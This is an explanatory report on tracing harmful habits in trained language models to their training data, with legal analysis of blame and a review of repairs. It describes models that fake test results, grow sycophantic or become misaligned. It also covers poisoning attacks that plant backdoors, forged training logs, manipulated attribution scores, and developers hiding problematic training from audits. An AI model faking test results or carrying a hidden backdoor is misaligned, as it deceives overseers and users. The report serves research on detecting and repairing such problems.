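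None of this shows that the habit depended on the Nerdy reward. The post reports no ablation, so we don't know whether a model trained without the reward would have had the habit anyway. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but that took the prompt out of use and left the trained model as it was. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting and mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit appeared without the prompt. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a later model without the habit wouldn't show which change was needed. The post gives good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit, but much weaker evidence that the habit wouldn't have appeared without it.

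### Nominating suspects and confirming them

Running a separate ablation for every piece of training data is impractical, so investigators usually pick candidates by score and then confirm them by retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

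Chen and colleagues used influence functions to score the texts that small Pythia models trained on while these heads were forming. Many of the highest-scoring texts were extremely repetitive, such as XML code or one meaningless string over and over. The researchers acknowledge that such scores don't imply causation, so they repeated the training with the original seeds and data order but ignored the gradients of the top texts, which made up at most 10% of the total. The heads then formed later or more weakly. Leaving out the same number of random texts had almost no effect, and duplicating the top texts made the heads form sooner.

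Chen and colleagues call the top texts necessary for the heads to develop, which is too strong, because the heads ended up about equally strong without them. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts in this period, the heads still grew noticeably stronger. Removing the top texts has a large effect if the target measure is a head's strength at a certain step, but almost none if it is the final strength. This distinction could matter for a harmful habit, because removing the nominated data might only delay it.

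The quality of the nominations also depends on the target. In *Concept Influence*, researchers at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI argue that ordinary influence functions tend to favour training texts that share words with the test example. When the example mentioned tax or the law in passing, the highest-scoring texts were about tax and the law. The researchers instead targeted a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as being "evil". A model fine-tuned on insecure code had an evil score of about 1%, while one fine-tuned only on the part that attribution had selected scored about 10%. The selected data can therefore teach the trait by themselves, but testing whether the original model's trait depended on them requires removing them from the training data.

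If removing the nominated data reduces the habit much more than removing random data does, the investigator may conclude that the habit depended on the nominated data. This conclusion applies to the run if the model was retrained with the original seed, and to the recipe if it was retrained with many seeds. If the habit survives, the score may have been wrong, or other data may have taught the model the same thing. Removing similar data along with the nominated data can help distinguish these explanations. Data that received no credit are never nominated, even if they were necessary for the habit. An investigator should therefore also remove a few sources that the scores did not nominate, such as an earlier phase of training that taught a skill the habit requires.

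### What the records must prove

Credit describes the run as recorded, so it is only as reliable as the records. A company under investigation may have reasons to change them. In a data forging attack, someone replaces a batch in the training log with different examples that would have produced nearly the same update. An investigator who trusted the log would then give credit to data that the run never used.

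Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that a well-informed verifier can usually detect current forgeries. The verifier repeats each step and measures how far the result is from the recorded parameters. When the forger replaced a whole batch at ordinary numerical precision, the discrepancy was at least 10,000 times larger than normal rounding differences. Replacing one example in a large batch was harder to detect, and the discrepancy was sometimes close to the normal level.

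This is a worry for forensics, where an investigator may well need to know whether a particular document was in a batch. It helps that the easiest examples to replace had a small loss and therefore a small gradient. First-order credit is proportional to the gradient, so these examples will usually have had little credit for that step.

The verifier also has to decide how much discrepancy to tolerate. Suliman and colleagues found no discrepancy when they used the same hardware and software with deterministic settings, but on a different graphics processor even an honest log showed some. A verifier that sets the limit using only its own machine could therefore reject an honest company's log. If training can be reproduced exactly across hardware, as in OPEN-1B, the verifier doesn't need a tolerance.

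Other systems provide less certainty but require less computation. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that developers commit to a random seed in advance, and that verifiers check whether the model briefly fits recent training examples unusually well. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that such checks can miss undeclared data. Their own system records a fingerprint of the model at every update in a signed log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and reruns a random selection of updates. A verifier can then check whether the run used a given example or left it out. The system slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

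Random checks are better at catching widespread cheating than a single false entry. If a verifier repeated only a random 1% of steps and 100 steps were false, it would miss all of them 37% of the time. It would miss a single false step 99% of the time. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes choosing steps by looking for unusual losses and update sizes. This cut the typical audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates in a way that those signals didn't reveal. An investigator who already suspects particular steps can check those directly.

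A record can also be authentic but contain too little information. The hashes in Nautiyal's logs could confirm that a given text was the one used in training, but calculating credit requires the full text of the rollouts. Re-collecting rollouts also requires a working copy of the environment and its grader.

Finally, people who expect scores to be calculated can try to manipulate them. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) kept the training data the same but trained models to give chosen examples high influence scores. They moved 64% to 88% of those examples to first place, depending on the dataset, while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. They used simple linear classifiers, and also proved that for some examples no choice of model can change the score. In-run credit doesn't prevent such manipulation, but a verified record of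 the run could reveal it, because the trainer would have had to depart from the declared procedure.

Contributors of data can manipulate scores too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024) reports experiments in which altered data raised the contributors' score-based payments by between 185% and 643%. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which several organizations each compute updates on their own data. One participant added synthetic examples of categories its data lacked, which raised its own score and lowered most of the others' scores without making the final model less accurate.

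These attacks are meant to produce a high score, but a supplier whose environment is under suspicion would want a low one. Gao and colleagues' results suggest one way to get it, since a participant's share can fall because of what someone else contributes. Verifying the log wouldn't expose this, because the synthetic examples really were part of the training and the scores may describe their effect correctly.

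## Assigning responsibility for a trained behaviour

A supplier has a reason to lower its score only if someone will use the score to assign blame. Courts have dealt with duplicate and competing causes for much longer than attribution researchers have, so legal tests of causation are a useful check on whether in-run credit is a good way to assign blame.

### The but-for test

Anglo-American law separates two questions about causation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. The first is whether the defendant's act was in fact a cause of the harm. The second, which lawyers call proximate cause, is how far the defendant's liability extends. The usual test for the first is the but-for test, which is whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did. It tests whether the harm depended on the act, and a run-fixed removal effect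 applies the same test to a training run.

Suppose suppliers A and B each sell a company 250 copies of the same poisoned document, and either set is enough to plant a backdoor. The one-parameter model from the redundancy case can represent the company's model. With a learning rate of 0.01, each copy moves $w$ one hundredth of the remaining distance to 1. If training uses all of A's copies and then all of B's, the loss falls from 0.5 to almost zero. Leaving out both suppliers' copies would prevent that fall entirely, but leaving out only one supplier's would reduce it by less than 1%, so on a strict but-for test neither supplier planted the backdoor.

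Courts reject this kind of result. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, both people who set the fires are liable. If one fire arrives first and burns the house down, only the person who set that fire is liable, because the house is already gone when the second fire arrives.

One attempt to rescue the but-for test is to ask whether the harm would have happened exactly as it did without the candidate cause. In training, this makes nearly everything a cause, since leaving out almost any document would change the final parameters slightly. The encyclopedia raises the same objection for ordinary harms.

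### NESS and substantial factor

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm, even if another sufficient set was also present. A's copies, the starting parameters and the company's training program were together sufficient for the backdoor, but the parameters and program alone were not. The same holds with B's copies in place of A's, so under this test both suppliers caused the backdoor.

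B's lawyer could answer that the model already had the backdoor when training reached B's copies, just as the house had already burned down. Whether this defence works depends on how we describe the run. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes the test with equations like those for the two rocks. A set of conditions is sufficient for an effect if the equation gives that effect whatever values the other variables take.

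In the simplest version, each supplier provides one copy and the learning rate is 1. If the variables are the successive values of $w$, then $w$ ends at 1 if it was already 1 after A's copy or if training uses B's copy. Either condition is sufficient, so A and B are both causes. But if the variables are the updates, A's update is 1 and B's is 0. A's update guarantees that B's is 0, whether or not training uses B's copy, so only A is a cause. A court can't use the NESS test to choose between these descriptions.

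The American Law Institute, whose Restatements of Torts many US courts rely on, used a looser test in the first two Restatements. It asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. This handles the merged fires, but mostly by saying very little. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, lists the considerations that were meant to guide it after a revision in 1948:

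- how many other factors contributed, and how much effect they had;
- whether the conduct started a force that was still active when the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it;
- how much time passed.

In-run credit, which looks like a natural measure for the first consideration, depends on the order of the copies. In the run with 250 copies from each supplier, A's block comes first, and A gets 99.3% of the credit and B gets 0.7%. A court that relied on credit would probably find that B was not a substantial factor. If B's block comes first, the shares are swapped. If the copies alternate, starting with one of A's, A gets 50.5% and B gets 49.5%.

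### How far liability extends

Wright mainly objects that "substantial factor" mixes the factual question of who contributed with the question of how far responsibility should extend. In-run credit could at most help with the factual question. The second question, proximate cause, depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether it came about by coincidence, and whether someone else's later act broke the causal chain.

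A later act usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was voluntary, independent of the defendant and highly culpable, so ordinary negligence isn't enough. If the company carelessly failed to check the documents, the suppliers would still be liable under this rule. If it found the backdoor and deliberately used it to harm customers, they might not be. The parameters and the credit would be the same in both cases.

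Wright also wants the causal question to focus on the wrongful part of the conduct. Selling environments is lawful, so for a supplier whose environment had a loophole, the question is whether the loophole contributed to the habit. Credit for the environment's rollouts doesn't separate the loophole's effect from that of the rest of the environment. The ablation at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to answering the legal question, because it disabled the loopholes and kept the programming problems.

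### Whether the order of the data matters

The company's program set the order of the documents, perhaps with a random number generator, and a different seed could have reversed the suppliers' shares of the credit. Neither supplier chose the order. Both did the same thing and could foresee the same result, so it's hard to see why one deserves more blame.

But the law gives some weight to luck. Chance may also determine which of two fires reaches a house first, and criminal law generally punishes people more severely for causing harm than for only trying to. A defender of credit could therefore say that A is liable despite being unlucky.

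I think the comparison with fires favours treating the suppliers equally. The owner of the house loses it when the first fire arrives, but a backdoor harms nobody until someone uses the model, and by then the company has trained it on both sets of documents. A's copies changed the parameters earlier but didn't make any customer's loss happen earlier, so the suppliers are more like people whose fires merged. The order would matter if the company had released a checkpoint between A's block and B's, since only A could have contributed to harm from that checkpoint.

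### Shapley values as shares of blame

Retraining-based Shapley gives A and B half each, regardless of their order. This seems a fairer way to divide the damages, but its four axioms are better suited to splitting a bill than to assigning fault.

The Shapley value's efficiency axiom makes the shares add up to the whole. This is right for compensation, because the victim should recover the loss once, but not for blame. Two people who independently set fire to a house aren't each half as bad as one person who does it alone. Joint and several liability in tort law can accommodate both points by letting the victim claim the full amount from either defendant. A Shapley division would be useful only afterwards, when the defendants split the cost between themselves.

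Symmetry gives equal shares for equal contributions, regardless of what people knew. If A poisoned the documents deliberately and B resold copies in good faith, their shares would still be equal. The null player axiom gives nothing to a participant who adds nothing to any group, which is fair for damages, but a supplier whose poison fails has still tried to sabotage the model. Linearity lets us add up shares of separate losses, which also makes sense for money, but a careless act isn't twice as careless because it injures two people instead of one.

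The result also depends on who counts as a player. Suppose the company is a player too, and harm occurs only if it trains on poisoned data from at least one supplier. If A is the only poisoner, the Shapley value gives A and the company half each. If B also supplies poisoned data, the company gets two thirds and A and B get one sixth each, so A's share falls from one half to one sixth because B did the same thing.

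Dividing credit step by step changes what the axioms guarantee. Symmetry guarantees identical suppliers equal credit only when their data are in the same batch, so it permits the split of 99.3% to 0.7%. An example that enables later learning can be a null player at its own step and get no credit, though it gets half when we divide credit for the result over whole datasets.

Linearity is the most questionable assumption here. Adding up credit across steps treats each step as if it had its own separate outcome. For blame, this would make sense if each step did its own harm, but only the finished model harms anyone. Suppose two suppliers provided the opposing examples in the long version of the overwriting case. One would owe 51 times the damage and the other would be owed 50 times the damage, which can't be a reasonable settlement.

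### Accountability scores for training stages

Investigators may also want to know which phase of development to blame. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage as a set of updates, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning. They treat the stage like the aspirin in a clinical trial and compare the outcomes with and without it:

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, w_T) - \gamma(x, w_T^{-S})$$

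Here $\gamma$ measures the model's performance on input $x$, for instance the log-probability of a given answer, and $w_T^{-S}$ denotes the final parameters if training had skipped only the updates in stage $S$. A positive $\tau_S$ means the stage raised $\gamma$.

To avoid retraining, they estimate how far each update in the stage moved the parameters and the optimizer's momentum, then carry that shift through the later steps as in the run-fixed calculation. The stage's score is the sum over its updates. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the total size of those shifts, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so the estimates should be most reliable for late stages.

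Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the results of retraining without each stage. On handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.946, compared with 0.942 for an adapted version of data value embedding. They also tested three-stage training on celebrity photographs, online comments and chest X-rays. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.98 and exceeded the adapted method's in eight of the nine comparisons.

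These correlations have limited relevance to blame. Each one compares estimated and actual effects across test inputs for a single stage, so it measures how well the method identifies the inputs that stage affected most. Doubling the method's estimates for one stage and halving them for another would change neither correlation, but the method would then divide blame between the two stages badly.

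Another experiment used the scores to find the source of an unwanted association. The researchers trained a network to recognize blonde hair, which was more common among women in the photographs. They split training into ten stages and scored each for its effect on predicting gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.086. These results support using the scores to choose what to investigate, at least for small models.

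When poisoned images were in separate batches, the scores clearly picked out those batches, but they did not when every batch contained some poison. Ordinary shuffling would spread a supplier's documents across batches in the same way.

The definition is a but-for test, so it also has the problem of duplicate causes. If we treat each supplier's block of documents as a stage, each stage's true effect is less than 1% of the total, so neither counts as accountable for the backdoor.

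Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their results as "definitive evidence of individual fault". A stage may reflect earlier decisions by different people about data collection, labelling and infrastructure. They recommend using the scores as part of a broader audit. They add that a malicious developer could use feedback from audits to hide problematic training or disclose only favourable results.

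### The case for in-run credit, and its limits

The best argument for using in-run credit here is that people are responsible for what they actually did. Someone who plants a backdoor can't excuse it by saying that another supplier would have planted it anyway. The law treats the first of two fires this way, even if the second would have done the same damage. In-run credit gives the same result, since nothing supplier B does later can reduce the credit supplier A has already earned. Removal effects would clear both suppliers, so two attackers who knew this could protect themselves by sending duplicates. Even retraining-based Shapley, with the company as a player, greatly reduces A's share because of B.

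Credit also avoids some speculation. In a US case about a drowned sailor, the court had to consider whether anyone would have thrown a missing life preserver in time, and whether he could have reached it. An investigator with complete records can measure what each update did without answering questions like these.

But this argument rules out only excuses that point to a later wrongdoer. B can still say that A's earlier poison left B's copies almost nothing to change. If a later wrongdoer is no excuse, it's unclear why an earlier one should be, at least when both contributed to the model before it harmed anyone.

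A high score also doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. The ordinary number lists that helped teach a model to answer in German looked harmless, and a supplier would have had no reason to suspect them. Even if the lists received a lot of credit, it would be unfair to call the supplier negligent, because negligence depends on what precautions a reasonable person would have taken.

Conversely, someone can be at fault and receive zero credit. Suppose an attacker supplies documents that have no effect on the target by themselves but make a second attacker's documents effective, as in the enabling case. The first attacker gets no credit, but the backdoor requires both sets of documents, so the first attacker passes both the but-for and NESS tests. The law ordinarily holds both wrongdoers fully liable when each contribution was necessary. Assigning responsibility by credit would reward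 attackers for splitting the work in this way and taking the earlier part.

The same problem arises if someone's data stop a later correction from working. The law often holds a person liable for stopping a lifeguard from saving a swimmer, but in the earlier example of double prevention, the data that blocked the correction scored zero. Decisions such as approving a purchase or skipping a safety check get no score, because they aren't training examples. Credit therefore can't identify everyone who is liable, but it may help divide damages among parties already known to be liable, since tort law sometimes considers the strength of each causal connection.

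### Presumptions in the EU's product liability rules

Under the revised Product Liability Directive (European Union, 2024), an injured person often won't need to trace a defect to its source in training. Software counts as a product, and liability doesn't require negligence. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. If a hidden backdoor makes an AI assistant delete someone's family photographs, the claimant has to show that the backdoor led to the deletion, but not which training documents created the backdoor.

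Two presumptions make even this easier. The court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court must also presume the defect, the link or both if, despite any disclosure of evidence, they are excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble to the European Union's directive gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut either presumption. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court requires, the court presumes that the product was defective.

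Training attribution becomes more relevant when the company tries to recover money from a supplier. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective, and the victim can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. Whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law. The directive gives no formula for dividing the liability. Its two presumptions of causation concern the link between defect and damage, so as worded they don't help the company prove that a supplier's data caused the defect.

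It is also uncertain whether training data count as a component. The definition includes intangible items integrated into a product, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that information, such as the content of an e-book, isn't a product. A training environment is software, so its supplier looks more like a manufacturer. But the supplier could argue that the environment was never integrated into the model, because the company used it in training and didn't ship it. A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. This defence might protect the supplier if the company chose a badly designed reward.

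The directive covers only harm to natural persons and excludes damage to property or data used for professional purposes. A business whose coding model fakes test results would usually have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

As of 5 December 2026, the new rules are about to take effect. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) applies them to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and some will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. It also noted that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

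Germany published its law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers, though a supplier's refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. The Swedish bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

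The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members opposed them.

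## Choosing a repair

Assigning responsibility for a harmful habit does not remove it from the model. A developer can retrain the model without the suspected source, alter the finished model, or change the pipeline that will produce the next one, and each of these repairs depends on a different prediction.

Before retraining, the developer needs to predict what the same recipe would produce without the source. This requires estimating a run-fixed removal effect if the data are fixed and the original seed is reused, or an across-run removal effect if the seeds are new. In reinforcement learning, the retrained model also gathers its own rollouts, so replaying the original ones is not enough.

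A developer who plans to alter the finished model wants to know how its current parameters will respond to more training, or how the model will respond to a new instruction. The developer cannot learn this from an account of how the original run would have gone if something had been different.

Changing the pipeline requires knowing the across-run effect for a recipe that nobody has run yet. The next model may be larger or start from different pretraining, and a source that caused a habit in the old model may not cause it in the new one.

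### What OpenAI did about the goblins

After tracing the goblin habit to the Nerdy reward, OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filter had to be selective because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. In the post, OpenAI doesn't report restarting that run without the reward, which would have been a repair by retraining. It instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

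The instruction acts on the finished model without changing its parameters, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. Retiring the Nerdy personality was a similar repair. Neither required knowing which rollouts the model had learned the habit from, but changing the reward did depend on the investigation.

### Why credit doesn't settle the choice

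Suppose in-run credit correctly shows that one environment taught a model to fake test results. If the developer removes that environment, the model may still learn the habit from another one with the same loophole. Credit may also fail to identify an earlier source that made the learning possible. Even if the developer finds that source, removing it may be a bad repair. For example, if it taught the model to read code, removing it would also leave the model unable to do honest coding work.

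A further problem is that reversing the environment's updates in the finished model leaves all later updates as they were. Later training started from parameters that the environment's updates had changed, so the later updates would also have been different if the environment had been left out of the run.

### Cleaning data for better average performance

Scores from a single run can still be useful for choosing data. Wang and colleagues scored texts in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile by their credit for lowering the loss on the Pile's held-out text. When they removed the roughly 16% of texts with negative scores, a retrained GPT-2 needed about 25% fewer iterations to reach a loss of 3.75. Removing texts chosen by influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

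Some of the negative texts were clearly low quality. Others may have scored badly only because they differed from the held-out text, so a developer with a different target might want to keep them.

In reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues built RINSE, a filter based on their RL-IF method. Training runs normally for a window of up to five rounds. RINSE then scores every record, discards some that appear to have done harm, returns to the start of the window and trains again on the rest. Its scores are estimated removal effects, not in-run credit, because they include each record's effect through the later updates in the window. The scores leave out the sampling effect, and the second pass replays the recorded rollouts.

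One of the methods they compared it with, IIF, does use in-run credit. IIF is the filter that Hu and colleagues built on TracIn scores for a single round. The table shows how much rollout data and computing time each filter needed to match standard training's performance, as a percentage of what standard training needed.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
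| Ant | 86.3 | 74.9 | 110.2 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 | 49.8 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8 | 47.1 | 94.9 | 67.9 |
| Hopper | 72.2 | 63.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 | 53.5 | 133.4 | 116.3 |

Filtering by credit for one round saved data on all six tasks, and filtering by estimated removal effects saved more. Liu and colleagues report that RINSE saved 42.8% of rollouts on average. But scoring and retraining take time, and both filters were slower than standard training on Ant and FrozenLake. Filtering too much can also lower the final reward. On HalfCheetah, the two most aggressive settings ended with a lower reward than no filtering.

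Liu and colleagues also tried RINSE on a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, which they trained to write less toxic text using a classifier's score as the reward. On average, RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, the model trained with RINSE wrote text at least as fluent and varied as the model trained the standard way.

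These tests all measure whether training improves on average, which is easier to achieve than eliminating one behaviour. Every harmful text the filter catches improves the average a little, and a few mistakes do little harm, but a single behaviour may survive until almost every source of it is gone. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so a filter that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents could leave the backdoor intact. Even the toxicity experiment sped up training towards something the reward already encouraged, and didn't remove a behaviour that training had created.

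### Filtering out one behaviour

Filtering sometimes reduces a specific behaviour. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which had started to comply with certain harmful requests after preference training. This training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and teaches the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Removing the pairs that a probe of the model's internal activity flagged and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%. *Concept Influence* reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the "evil" score on every dataset it tested.

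Removing the most influential examples can also have only a small effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, so the scores did carry information about which examples mattered. But training on a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the full rate of misalignment, so removing 20% still leaves many times more bad advice than is needed to cause it.

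In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on a sample of its usual instruction data and looked at seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents that various attribution methods ranked highest, then retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing documents at random, with refusing harmful requests the clear exception. Redundancy can't easily explain these failures, since only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less.

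Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data elicits that persona. If so, the source is in an earlier phase of training, and filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove it. Rosser and Lee's methods did much better when they knew the source of the problem. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, a language model acting as judge found nearly all the bad advice, and removing what it flagged cut misalignment from 19% to zero.

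### Sycophancy with no guilty examples

A habit can also come from a dataset as a whole rather than from any identifiable part of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. During preference training, the rate at which OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer rose from 12% to 32%.

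Almost none of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs resemble this behaviour. Only 11 contain a factual correction by the user, and in those the model's agreement is appropriate. Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but sycophancy barely changed. They estimate that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without affecting the sycophancy.

The cause was how the developers had made the pairs. In about half of them, a large model had written every chosen answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training pushed the student towards whatever distinguished the two, including a tendency that wasn't visible in any one pair. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels in this half, the student's sycophancy fell from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 other students, the ratio between the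 two teacher models' sycophancy rates predicted much of the variation in the student's rate.

Exact in-run credit could be correct here and still help little with filtering, because it might divide the whole increase among a very large number of pairs, each with a tiny positive score. A developer who wants to fix the next model should instead choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, a choice that is not itself a training example.

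Other training recipes may need a different repair. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy in the models it tests comes largely from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often adds little on most benchmarks. Blank and colleagues, who tested for sycophancy differently, also found that preference training slightly reduced it in another model, Tülu 3. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the difference is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Deleting every agreeable answer would therefore remove good examples along with bad ones.

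### Rewriting instead of deleting

The results from reversed labels suggest that changing what a model learns from an example can have a larger effect than deleting the example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two directly on four language models. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples and then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers.

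Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers reliably made the models decline more or less often, as intended, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

An influence score can therefore show a developer where to intervene even if it poorly predicts what happens after deletion. But a rewritten example is new training data. If a model stops faking test results after a developer replaces some of its training examples with honest ones, the honest examples may be suppressing a habit the model learned from other data. The repair would have succeeded, but it wouldn't confirm that the replaced examples caused the faking.

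Rewriting the training documents doesn't always work either. Rosser and Lee removed all the bold formatting from theirs, and the retrained model used bold just as often.

### Unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which alter a finished model to remove the effects of certain data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "unlearning" covers two goals. The goal of untraining is to produce the model that would have resulted from training without a specific list of examples. The goal of unlearning, in their narrower sense, is to produce a model that was never trained on any example of the behaviour being removed, including examples missing from the list.

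Untraining the examples with the most credit may not remove a habit, even if the untraining works perfectly. If other examples teach the same habit, the untrained model will still have it, as would a model retrained without the credited examples. To remove the habit, the developer needs unlearning, using the credited examples as a sample of what to remove.

Existing methods often fail to meet even the more modest goal. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models still had a backdoor after state-of-the-art unlearning, while models retrained on only the clean data did not. *MUBox* (2025) gave unlearning methods the exact list of poisoned images and found that success varied significantly with the type of attack and the setting. The data to blame had already been identified in these tests, so better attribution wouldn't have helped.

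Part of the difficulty is that the right correction depends on the order of training. The toy model from the start of the report, with its learning rate of 0.1, shows why. It ended at 2.28 when A came before B and at 2.44 when B came before A. Without B, it would have ended at 2.6 in both cases. A common way to unlearn B is gradient ascent, which takes a step that raises the loss on B instead of lowering it:

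$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times 2(w - 1)$$

This moves 2.28 to 2.536 and 2.44 to 2.728. The first result is too low and the second is too high, and the gap between them has grown from 0.16 to 0.192. Each further step multiplies the gap by 1.2, so after ten steps it is about 1.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a general version of this for linear models with many parameters. When two models have been trained on the same data in different orders, an unlearning method that uses only gradients on the data to be forgotten can make their predictions diverge exponentially, so they can't both match the retrained model.

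Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders and made each model unlearn the same dataset. The resulting loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 20% between orders. Unlearning was generally slowest when that dataset had come last. The toy model shows a mild form of this effect, since B's gradient is smaller when the model has just moved towards B's target.

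The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or that prepare for unlearning during training. A developer with full records of the run may therefore be able to do better. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that an unlearning guarantee covering every possible training algorithm can't do better than retraining, which is another reason to use the run's history.

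A repaired model may also relearn what it lost. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models whose pretraining data had been filtered resisted relearning dangerous knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn such knowledge when the relevant tokens had been filtered out of its pretraining as it did after unlearning. *DETER* (2026) made relearning harder still by both filtering documents and suppressing the knowledge during pretraining.

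These results favour changing the pipeline over altering the finished model, at least for knowledge. But the filters selected documents by subject, not by attribution scores. A habit such as faking test results may also be harder to filter out than facts, because a model can learn it by trial and error.

### A procedure for testing a repair

An instruction like the one in Codex can reduce the harm while the investigation continues. For a repair that requires changing the training, a developer could proceed as follows:

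1. Rank the sources by in-run credit for the behaviour, after checking the scores against measured changes at a few actual updates.

2. Remove the highest-ranked sources in groups, such as all the tasks that share a loophole, because the scores of near-duplicates don't add up to their joint effect. For comparison, also remove a random group of the same size and an earlier phase of training that got no credit.

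3. Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the group first came up. For fixed data, later batches should stay as they were, which *LoRIF* achieved by making the affected batch one example smaller. In reinforcement learning, the model should generate fresh rollouts. If the habit comes back whichever group is missing, its source may lie before the checkpoint, and the developer should try an earlier one.

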